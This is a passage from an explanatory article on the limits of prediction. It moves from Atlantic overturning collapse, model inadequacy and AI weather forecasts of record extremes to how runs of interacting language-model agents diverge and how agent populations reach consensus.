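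Lorenz expected that the first models to successfully simulate the start and end of ice ages would contain random numbers, to represent processes that the equations leave out. Random kicks generally turn an intransitive system into an almost intransitive one, because a rare series of them eventually pushes it into the other regime. A forecaster then needs to know how long the regimes last. In the example above, a forecast that the next century will have the statistics of the present regime is right 99 per cent of the time, unless a forcing changes the odds of leaving the regime.

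### Abrupt change in the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The northern water sinks because it is cold and salty, so fresh water from rain or melting ice weakens the flow. According to the climate news site Carbon Brief, Henry Stommel used a simple model in 1961 to propose that such a circulation could have two stable regimes. A simplified version of the model shows how one could replace the other. A temperature contrast drives a flow of strength 1, and a salinity contrast s opposes it:

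q = 1 − s

ds/dt = f − |q|s

Here q is the strength of the circulation, f is the supply of fresh water, and |q|s is the rate at which the flow removes the salinity contrast. A strong flow keeps the contrast small, which keeps the flow strong. Setting ds/dt to zero gives a strong circulation of q = (1 + √(1 − 4f))/2, which exists only when f is at most 0.25. It also gives a weak, reversed circulation of q = (1 − √(1 + 4f))/2, which exists on both sides of that threshold. After a small disturbance, the strong circulation recovers at the rate √(1 − 4f).

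| Fresh water f | Strong circulation | Reversed circulation | Recovery rate of the strong circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.15 | 0.82 | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.26 | None | −0.21 | None |

A straight line through the strong circulation's values at f = 0.05 and f = 0.20 predicts 0.63 at f = 0.26, but the model gives −0.21. The smooth record contains almost no sign of the collapse, because it covers only states on one side of the threshold. Reducing f to 0.20 afterwards does not restore the strong circulation, because the reversed circulation is also stable at that value.

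#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Carbon Brief reports that climate models of increasing complexity have also produced two stable states of the Atlantic overturning circulation. *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, 2026) reviews whether the present-day circulation has them.

Even the recent trend is in dispute. Dijkstra's review cites reconstructions in which the circulation has weakened by about 15 per cent since the mid-twentieth century. But The Daily Climate's *Scientists debate whether key Atlantic Ocean current is weakening* describes a reconstruction, based on heat exchange between air and sea, that shows no long-term weakening from 1963 to 2017. Direct measurements cover only about two decades. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's summary, *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026), reports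 that four arrays of moored instruments show a decline along the western boundary of the ocean. The flow along the eastern boundary strengthened, which may make the total change look smaller.

Projections for 2100 differ even more. The Watchers gives the standard average across climate models as a weakening of 32 ± 37 per cent, a range that includes no weakening. A study published in April 2026 gave more weight to models that match ocean observations, and ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026) explains that correcting errors in the saltiness of the South Atlantic's surface increased the projected decline. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) gives the study's result as a weakening of 51 ± 8 per cent for intermediate emissions and 19.5 ± 25.4 per cent for low ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Bonan and colleagues,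 which also used observations to narrow the range but found a weakening of 18–43 per cent across all scenarios.

The 2025 range and the 2026 range for intermediate emissions only just meet, at 43 per cent. Both leave out much of the uncertainty about which observations to use and how, so the narrow range of ±8 points probably overstates what researchers know. Outside experts told Live Science that the 2026 findings were far from settling the question. A circulation at half its strength could be stable or already on its way to another regime, so the percentage alone does not show whether it will collapse.

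#### Dating a collapse

Some researchers have looked for warnings in the fluctuations of the circulation instead of its average strength. In the simple model, recovery slows as f approaches 0.25. Disturbances then last longer, so fluctuations become larger and successive values more alike, a change called *critical slowing down*. The square of the recovery rate is 1 − 4f, so if f rises steadily, the square falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the threshold. Extending the line to zero gives a date for reaching the threshold.

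*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, 2023) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to sea-surface temperatures since 1870. It estimates a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) varies the temperature data and the assumptions, and gets collapse dates ranging from 2050 to 8065.

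The range is so wide because the extrapolated date is very sensitive to errors in the recovery rate. If the rate is 0.30 per year in one fifty-year period and 0.20 in the next, a straight line through their squares, 0.09 and 0.04, reaches zero 40 years after the middle of the later period. A recovery rate λ estimated from T years of fluctuations has a standard error of about √(2λ/T), which is 0.09 per year here. If the later rate were one standard error higher, at 0.29, the line would take about 700 years to reach zero.

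The method also assumes that the forcing will keep rising as before, that temperature is a good proxy for the circulation, and that the system is approaching this kind of threshold. Random disturbances could also make the circulation collapse before it reaches the threshold. Slower recovery can therefore be a reason for concern, but the available records are not enough to predict when a collapse would happen.

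### Small errors in the equations

Smith used the term *model inadequacy* for errors that no choice of settings can remove. Lorenz had described an example in 1975. Some climate models used the average winds at each moment to calculate how much heat and momentum large storms were carrying towards the poles. But storms need a day or two to adjust to new winds, and by then the winds have usually changed again, so no formula based only on the current average winds can be exactly right.

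With Smith and two other colleagues, the philosopher Roman Frigg developed a broader argument in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014). It concerns what became known as the *hawkmoth effect*, the counterpart of the butterfly effect for errors in the equations. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The equations of every climate model differ from those of the real climate.
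2. In a nonlinear model, even a small difference in the equations can lead to a very different forecast distribution.
3. Varying the starting states and settings of an inadequate model does not remove this error.
4. No general result shows that climate models are immune to it.
5. Detailed probabilities from such models are therefore an unsafe basis for decisions unless there is separate evidence that they are right.

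Their demonstration uses an imaginary fish population, and a similar calculation shows the effect. If x is the population, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a model gives next year's value as y = 4x(1 − x), while the real value is y − 0.02y(1 − y). The model's error in a single year is never more than 0.005. A forecaster knows that the population is now between 0.1999 and 0.2001 and runs an ensemble from that range. After seven years, the ensemble lies between 0.10 and 0.12, but the real population is between 0.35 and 0.39, a range to which the forecast gives zero probability.

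An error in the equations that ruins a seven-year probability forecast can leave the climatology, or long-run statistics, almost unchanged. Here the model's population averages 0.500 and the real one about 0.4975. The real population is below one half 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the model.

Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, object that the demonstration rests on special models. Climate models need not behave badly just because some simple equations do, and the lack of a general guarantee is not evidence of failure. Scientists also have physical reasons to trust particular projections. If greenhouse gases reduce the heat the Earth loses to space, the Earth has to warm until it again loses as much heat as it absorbs, whatever the details of the weather. The record of past projections of global temperature supports this reasoning.

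The fish example supports the critics on long-run averages, but the statistics of some systems are more sensitive to errors in the equations. If the rule is x → rx(1 − x), the population varies irregularly at r = 3.82. At r = 3.83, it settles into a cycle of three values: 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A change of 0.3 per cent in one constant replaces a broad distribution with three points. We therefore cannot tell from the size of an error in the equations how much it affects the statistics.

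The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Frigg and his colleagues mainly criticized detailed local probabilities, such as those that official British projections gave for areas 25 km across. The balance of energy constrains the global mean much more tightly than it constrains rainfall in one such area. For local statistics, agreement between differently built models is useful evidence, though the models may share a fault.

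### Conditions outside the record

A formula can fit all available observations and still fail under new conditions. For this reason, Lorenz urged caution in 1975 about using some climate models to study ice ages. These models used the average temperature at each latitude to calculate how much sunlight the Earth reflects. Instruments had measured that relation only during an interglacial period, and it may have been different when ice sheets covered much of the northern continents.

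Neural networks for weather forecasting raise the same concern on a larger scale, because they learn all their relations from past data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested such networks on values from 2020 that were more extreme than any in the 1979–2017 data for the same place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, counting neighbouring grid cells separately.

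Across all weather conditions, the neural networks GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, at most lead times. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors than every network at almost all lead times. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if their predictions were softly capped near the most extreme value in their training data.

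#### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred favors those that predict records too often, because false alarms on other days are not counted. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and ran further tests, including one on events for which the forecasts predicted a record, and HRES still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on the same forecasts for 2022 and found that the ranking depended on the score. The table shows its results for heat records, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

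| Forecast | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Predicted records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES had the smallest errors on record days, but at longer lead times it did considerably worse than all three networks on a score that also counts false alarms. That score is biased too, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from errors that recalibration could remove, and found that all four sets of forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes.

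Much of the networks' tendency to underpredict extremes comes from training on squared error, which is minimised by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that the possible temperatures at a place have a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the record there is 35 °C. The chance of a new record is 16 per cent, but a network that correctly predicts the mean never predicts a record. A physics-based run drawn at random from the same distribution predicts a record 16 per cent of the time, though mostly on the wrong days.

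This explains the missing records but not all of HRES's advantage. Even on record days, a random run from the correct distribution has a larger mean-square error than the distribution's average. HRES predicted about 50 per cent too many heat records, which improves its score when only record days are counted. It did not predict too many cold or wind records, so its smaller errors there may reflect a real advantage. The comparison data came from ECMWF's own system, which may also partly explain those smaller errors.

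#### Networks that forecast probabilities

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between an average and a single run. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used land temperatures from 2022 to compare operational versions of GenCast and of FGN, a newer network trained on the CRPS, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21 per cent for GenCast and 9–17 per cent for FGN. Three days ahead, the mean-square error of the forecast probabilities for records was 21 per cent lower with GenCast and 24 per cent lower with FGN than with the physics-based ensemble.

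After statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed fewer records (9–16 per cent), but it then predicted records too often. The correction improved its probabilities by only 14 per cent, so removing a simple bias does not fully explain the networks' advantage.

These results depend partly on what counts as a record. ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818 record values for 2022 and the ERA5 reconstruction contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The networks were last trained on the operational analyses. When tested against ERA5, they lost much of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physics-based ensemble. They again did better when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither network had trained directly. FGN's errors in the probability of a record were 10 per cent lower after 72 hours and 19 per cent lower after 84 hours.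 The study covers only one year and one variable, but it contradicts the general claim that physics-based models forecast record heat better.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. It also found that FGN gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble for the positions of tropical cyclones in about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025.

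A local record is also a mild test of extrapolation, because similar weather may have occurred elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 that GraphCast predicted well, possibly for this reason. They also cite an experiment in which another network forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Wessel and colleagues claim only that any weakness in extrapolating beyond the training data did not make the networks' forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's.

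A changed climate is a harder test. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that a smaller error over a few days does not guarantee a more accurate simulated climate or response to forcing. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a joint comparison of such networks, therefore also examines their long-term averages and trends, and how they extrapolate to warmer climates.

### Conditions for statistical predictability

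These failures imply that forecasters can predict the statistics of a system if the following conditions hold:

- Runs from widely different starting states arrive at the same statistics. Otherwise, the forecaster must know which regime the system is in and have reason to expect it to stay there.
- The averaging period is much longer than the system's memory, including the time it spends in each regime.
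- The external conditions are known, or the forecast states which conditions it assumes.
- The forcing does not carry the system across a threshold during the forecast period. A smooth past record is not enough to establish this.
- Small changes to the model's equations cause only small changes in the statistic of interest. Differently built models can test this, and a physical constraint such as the balance of energy can support it.
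- The relations in the model still hold under the new conditions, either because they follow from laws that apply there or because someone has tested them there.
- The record contains enough independent cases to estimate the statistic and to check the forecasts, with false alarms counted as well as misses.

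## How runs of interacting AI agents diverge

Forecasters have to limit themselves to statistics only when they cannot predict a system's trajectory. Whether they can predict an AI ecosystem's trajectory depends on whether small differences between runs of interacting agents grow. An agent here is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, each time adding the results of its earlier actions or other agents' messages to its input. Researchers have compared nearly identical runs of single models, coding agents and committees of five agents, and found that they often diverge early. It is much less certain that the differences grow exponentially, as they do in Lorenz's convection model.

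### How one token changes the rest of a run

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes this as a map from each context to the next. Let sₙ be the context after n tokens, meaning all the text the model receives as input. The model gives every possible next token v a score z_v, and the program that runs it picks token y with probability

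P(y) = e^(z_y/T)/Σᵥ e^(z_v/T).

It then appends y to the context, so that sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, y), and repeats the step. T is the *temperature*. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 0.1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 52 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 73 per cent at T = 0.1, and this share approaches 100 per cent as T approaches zero. The limit is called *greedy decoding*. It has no random element, so each context should have exactly one future, like a state in Lorenz's equations.

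Each token an agent generates joins its context, so one different token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. In a group, the change also spreads to any agent that reads the message. It often makes no practical difference, but it can lead to a different argument or action.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two software repair runs at temperature 0 in which the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

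The example comes from 60,000 runs, in which three models attempted 500 such tasks ten times in each of several configurations. Among pairs of runs that diverged, the first different token came at a median position of 5 for DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median was 9 at temperature 0.6 and 32 at temperature 0. At the higher temperatures, random draws alone could explain the differences, so the differences are not evidence of sensitive dependence. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but it only delayed the divergence. The share of tasks solved varied much less than the text, by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points among ten runs of the same configuration.

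### Rounding errors and near ties

With identical prompts and greedy decoding, the first difference between runs usually comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

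Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how they divide the work. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different tokens depending on whether a server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a finding by Thinking Machines Lab that this is a primary reason most online language models seem nondeterministic. Even at temperature 0, a customer who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers because other customers' requests have changed.

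Such tiny errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75 and 43.91 per cent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 per cent in another. They tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. More than 90 per cent of one reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent with 32-bit numbers.

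The model's accuracy on these 500 problems had a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points across the 12 combinations, although nearly all the answers differed in wording. On another test, with 30 problems, it was 9.15 points. The share of heads has a standard deviation of 2.2 points in 500 fair coin tosses and 9.1 points in 30, so the difference in test size may explain much of this contrast.

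Engineers can reduce the problem with extra computation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) recalculated token scores in 32-bit precision whenever the top scores were close. On one type of processor, this raised the share of outputs that matched exactly between two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, when errors from earlier layers of the model dominated.

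### Hidden differences before the first changed token

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) examined how runs differ before their text does. They made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then generated text greedily from each version. In about 90 per cent of pairs, both versions began with the same tokens. During this stretch, the difference persisted in the model's internal numbers and sometimes shrank. Eventually one token changed, and the distance between the runs jumped and soon levelled off.

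Jaca and colleagues then limited how many previous tokens the model could use. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged, and with slightly longer windows they diverged almost immediately. With intermediate windows, the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it had changed any token, so the runs stayed identical. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged again, but later. A small difference can therefore affect later text only while the context contains it or a token it changed. The study tested only small models, but in a group of agents, shared messages give a difference many ways to enter the context.

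### Committees of five agents

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. They used 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and a window of earlier arguments, normally 15 of them. It returned a new argument and its numerical preferences among the options.

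Their main test removed all randomness by running the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single processor with greedy decoding and fixed settings. Exact reruns of the whole discussion were identical. They then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten AI-generated rewordings and nine versions with different formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

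Despite this, the committees' preferences moved apart over the rounds in almost all the scenarios, and their final decisions often differed. This happened whether or not the agents had assigned roles. Shimao and colleagues measure the *fragility* of a decision as the share of versions that did not lead to the most common choice. With three options and 20 versions, it cannot exceed 0.65, because at least seven versions must agree. A fragility of 0.6 means the most common choice came from eight of the 20 versions.

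For comparison, the researchers also had the agents judge each scenario once, independently. Fragility was often, though not always, lower than after discussion, especially in the scenarios where it had been high. So the rewordings already changed some individual judgements, and discussion tended to magnify the effect.

This test doesn't fully isolate sensitive dependence on the starting state. Each agent received the reworded scenario in all 100 rounds, so the rewording resembles a small constant forcing more than a small error at the start. A cleaner test would change the wording only in the first round.

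#### The divergence index

To measure how fast runs separate, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences in each round, which gives three numbers that add up to 1. If two runs have average preferences of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of runs in round t. The divergence index λ̂ is the slope of a straight line fitted to ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20.

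If the growth is exponential, λ̂ plays the same role as the Lyapunov exponent. The doubling time is then ln 2/λ̂, and the distance grows by a factor of e^(17λ̂) over the 17 intervals between rounds 3 and 20. The table applies these formulas to the slopes reported for one health scenario. The slopes come from about 20 repeated runs per committee through commercial online services, with identical prompts at temperature 0, not from the deterministic test. The uniform committees used GPT-4.1-mini for all five agents, and the mixed ones used five different models.

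| Committee | Slope per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| Uniform, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Mixed, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |
| Mixed, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

Roles increased the slope in the uniform committee but reduced it in the mixed one, so more variety among the agents does not always make runs diverge faster. The most important role seemed to be the chair, who synthesises the discussion. Removing that role lowered the slope in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was strong in only two.

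A positive slope is weak evidence of exponential growth. In the uniform committee without roles, the discussion ends before the gap between runs has time to double. When a quantity grows by a factor of only 1.5, an exponential curve and a straight line with the same endpoints differ by about 2 per cent at the midpoint.

Random drift is another possible explanation. In the online runs, rounding and other irregularities can add new differences in every round. If each run's average preferences change by small, independent random steps, the distance between runs after t rounds grows in proportion to √t, even if nothing amplifies it. Fitting a straight line to ln √t over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of 0.051, almost the same as the slopes for the two committees with roles. Only the mixed committee without roles has a slope well above this. Shimao and colleagues consider the deterministic test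 stronger evidence that small differences grow, but the online runs stronger evidence that deployed committees are unreliable.

#### Shorter memory

Shimao and colleagues found that reducing the window of earlier arguments from 15 to 3 lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, and a window of 1 lowered it in both scenarios tested. This fits the idea that agents amplify differences by repeatedly reacting to the same earlier arguments. But the memory tests also used the online services, so they do not measure how much a shorter window would lower the slope in the deterministic setting. Even a short window leaves some memory, because every agent still receives the table of current positions.

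### Following a single branch

In a later study, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, altered a committee's run at one moment only, which avoids the problem of the repeated rewording. The committee again had five agents and 20 rounds, and it discussed how to finance universal health coverage. Before each intervention, they checked that the run could reproduce the original tokens exactly. They then added a small displacement to the model's internal numbers while it was generating a single token:

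Δh = ε|h|v.

Here h is the list of internal numbers at a late layer, v is a vector of length 1, and ε is the relative size of the displacement. The experiment compared tokens with a low *margin*, where the two highest scores were close, to tokens with a high margin. A *branch* is any difference from the original text within the next ten tokens.

Of 5,120 trials at low-margin tokens, 604 produced a branch, compared with none of 2,560 at high-margin tokens. One eighth of the trials in each group were controls with no displacement. The following rates exclude these controls and show the larger displacements separately.

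| Relative displacement ε | Branches at low-margin tokens | Branches at high-margin tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4.4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
| 1.0 | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |

The direction of the displacement also mattered. Displacements chosen to reduce the margin produced a branch in 43 per cent of 360 trials, while those in the opposite direction did so in 2.5 per cent. Near ties are thus where a small internal change can alter the text. The trials came from only five points in one discussion, but further tests with other scenarios and a smaller model found the same contrast, with only a few branches at high-margin tokens.

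Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also continued 15 of the low-margin branches to the end of the discussion. The text remained different in all 15, but preferences or decisions changed in only four, and the final decision in three. A committee can therefore reach the same decision through a different discussion. Because the researchers selected these branches and the displacements did not imitate natural errors, 3 in 15 does not estimate how often a changed token alters a real decision. The study also did not include matched single-agent runs, so it cannot show that groups amplify such changes more than single agents do.

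### Are these systems chaotic?

The largest Lyapunov exponent involves two limits. The initial difference must approach zero, and the time over which its growth is averaged must approach infinity:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀).

For text, the first limit does not exist, because the smallest possible change is one token. The computer stores a model's internal numbers with limited precision, so they only look continuous. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input of the model Llama-3.1-8B in extremely small steps. Most steps did not change its internal output, but a few made it jump. The change in output divided by the size of the step had a median of zero and a mean in the millions. As the steps shrink, this ratio is either zero or increasingly large, so it does not settle on a growth rate. Higher precision moved the jumps to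 smaller scales but did not remove them.

Computers also run Lorenz's equations with limited precision, so this alone would not rule out chaos. But in his model the rounding error is tiny compared with the width of the attractor. If the ratio is about 10⁻¹⁵, an error can double some 50 times before it saturates, which is enough to measure its growth rate. The fastest-diverging committee in the health scenario went through about 2.3 doublings. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fitted the divergence of their runs poorly, and that discrete tokens prevented a robust estimate of the exponent. They still describe their model as showing signatures of chaos, because differences grow while the internal states stay within bounds. These properties suggest chaos, but many non-chaotic systems also have both for a limited time.

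The second limit fails because runs are short and, as Farid points out, the context keeps growing. A growing context never returns to an earlier state, so we can't apply Lorenz's argument that a bounded system which never repeats must be unstable. If the context has a maximum length, the number of possible contexts is finite. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic settings, the run must eventually return to an earlier context and repeat from there forever. This could take far longer than any practical run, though small models such as GPT-2 often fall into repetition loops much sooner.

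Agent runs may still have sensitive dependence. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that sensitive dependence doesn't require a positive Lyapunov exponent, because finite differences can grow rapidly in a finite time at rates the exponent does not capture. The deterministic committees and the branch experiments show sensitive dependence in this sense, since small changes can alter later text and sometimes decisions. "Sensitive dependence over a finite run" describes these results better than "chaos". Shimao and colleagues likewise call their index an operational measure of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

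If errors grow exponentially, halving the initial error extends the predictability horizon by one doubling time. If the error instead stays about the same size until a near tie between tokens occurs, halving it roughly halves the chance of a changed token at each step, and so doubles the expected time before a token changes. Researchers could distinguish these cases by varying the error over several orders of magnitude and recording when the first token changes. The comparison of BF16 with 32-bit numbers shows that smaller errors greatly reduce divergence, but it does not show which rule applies.

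Agent runs also differ from the weather in that their initial error can be zero. Someone who controls the model, the hardware and all the inputs can run an exact copy and learn the outcome in advance. Outside observers cannot do this with an online service, and neither can its operator when agents respond to people or websites whose future behaviour is unknown.

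## Regularities in populations of AI agents

Nearly identical runs of interacting agents often diverge, so a forecaster has to look for properties that stay the same from run to run. Researchers have looked for such properties in simulated populations of two to about ten thousand agents, and on a social network built for AI agents. Some properties are very regular, sometimes because of how agents influence one another and sometimes because every copy of a model shares a preference.

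### The majority rule

The simplest case is a group choosing between two options when nothing favours either. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave half the agents the meaningless opinion "k" and the other half "z". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

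Let m be the average opinion, with one option counted as +1 and the other as −1, so that a split of 75 to 25 per cent gives m = 0.5. In groups of 50, nine of the ten models tested chose the +1 option with a probability close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The constant β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very large β they always side with the majority. The same formula describes a simple model of a magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

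An agent that has just updated has an expected opinion of P − (1 − P) = tanh(βm). If each agent updates once per round on average, the opinion of a large group therefore follows

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m,

and it settles where m = tanh(βm). For small m, tanh(βm) is about βm, so dm/dt ≈ (β − 1)m. With β = 0.8, any small lead shrinks by roughly a fifth per round, and the only solution is m = 0. The group stays near an even split and no consensus forms. With β = 1.2, a small lead grows instead, doubling about every 3.5 rounds, until m levels off near 0.66 or −0.66. About 83 per cent of the agents then hold the same opinion.

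β thus predicts the strength of the consensus but not its direction. The equation stays the same if m changes sign, so a group that starts evenly split is equally likely to end on either side, depending on chance in the first few rounds. The average of m over many runs is zero, although hardly any run ends at zero. In Lorenz's terms, an infinitely large group with β above 1 is intransitive, and a finite one is almost intransitive.

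### The dispute over critical group size

A large majority is not yet unanimity. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent that updates picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. This is less than one if

β > ½ ln N.

Above this threshold, groups become unanimous quickly. Below it, unanimity requires all the dissenters to disappear at once, and the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with N. The table shows the results of both formulas for several values of β.

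| β | Size of m at consensus | Agents on the majority side | Largest group that easily becomes unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% | A handful |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 83% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | 20 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 97% | 45 |
| 3.0 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 400 |

For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which β drops to ½ ln N. They estimate it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above this threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, though all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

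In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) disputes that these numbers are limits on consensus. If β stays above 1, the equation m = tanh(βm) has a consensus solution for a group of any size, so a limit can exist only if β falls below 1 as the group grows. Itkin attributes the fall to the difficulty of spotting a narrow majority in a long list. Models recognised a 75 to 25 per cent majority perfectly at every list length, and only narrow majorities became harder to detect as the list grew. When Itkin added the totals for each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling. Two newer reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed even narrow majorities without error and had no critical size.

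The disagreement is partly about definitions. Itkin defines the critical size as the group size at which β reaches 1 and any majority dissolves, while De Marzo and colleagues define it as the size at which unanimity becomes rare. Itkin measured a constant β of about 1.9 for a DeepSeek model and concluded that its critical size is infinite. According to the table, 97 per cent of such agents would agree in a group of any size, but groups of more than about 45 would rarely be unanimous. The different definitions also help explain why Itkin's critical size for GPT-4o, about 900, is so much larger than 80.

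The explanation based on list reading is less secure. De Marzo and colleagues found that longer lists made little difference to models on a simple counting task, and Itkin found no decline when GPT-4o only had to say which opinion was more common. The model could evidently find the majority in a long list, but followed it less reliably when asked which opinion it wanted to support. The totals may have helped by drawing attention to the majority rather than making up for an inability to count.

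### Built-in bias

Language models often favour one label over another, regardless of what the other agents say. De Marzo and colleagues offset this bias by randomly swapping the two labels throughout each run, so that a bias toward "k" could not favour either side for long. The direction of the agents' consensus was therefore unpredictable partly because of the experiment's design. When the labels were "yes" and "no", the bias toward "yes" was so strong that swapping could not restore the majority rule.

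A constant h represents such a bias in the formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm + h)].

Even a small h can determine the direction of the consensus. With β = 1.2 and h = 0.06, an agent in an evenly split group picks the +1 option 53 per cent of the time. The equation m = tanh(1.2m + 0.06) has a single solution, m ≈ 0.74, so a consensus on the other option is no longer possible. If h is slightly smaller, both consensuses remain possible, but a large group that starts evenly split still moves to the favoured side. A forecaster who knows the sign of h can then predict the direction as well as the strength.

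De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured conformity and bias separately in three small open-weight models. Agents sat on a square grid, saw only the "yes" or "no" of their four nearest neighbours, and answered which state they would like to have. If k is the sum of the neighbours' answers, from −4 to 4, the fitted rule is

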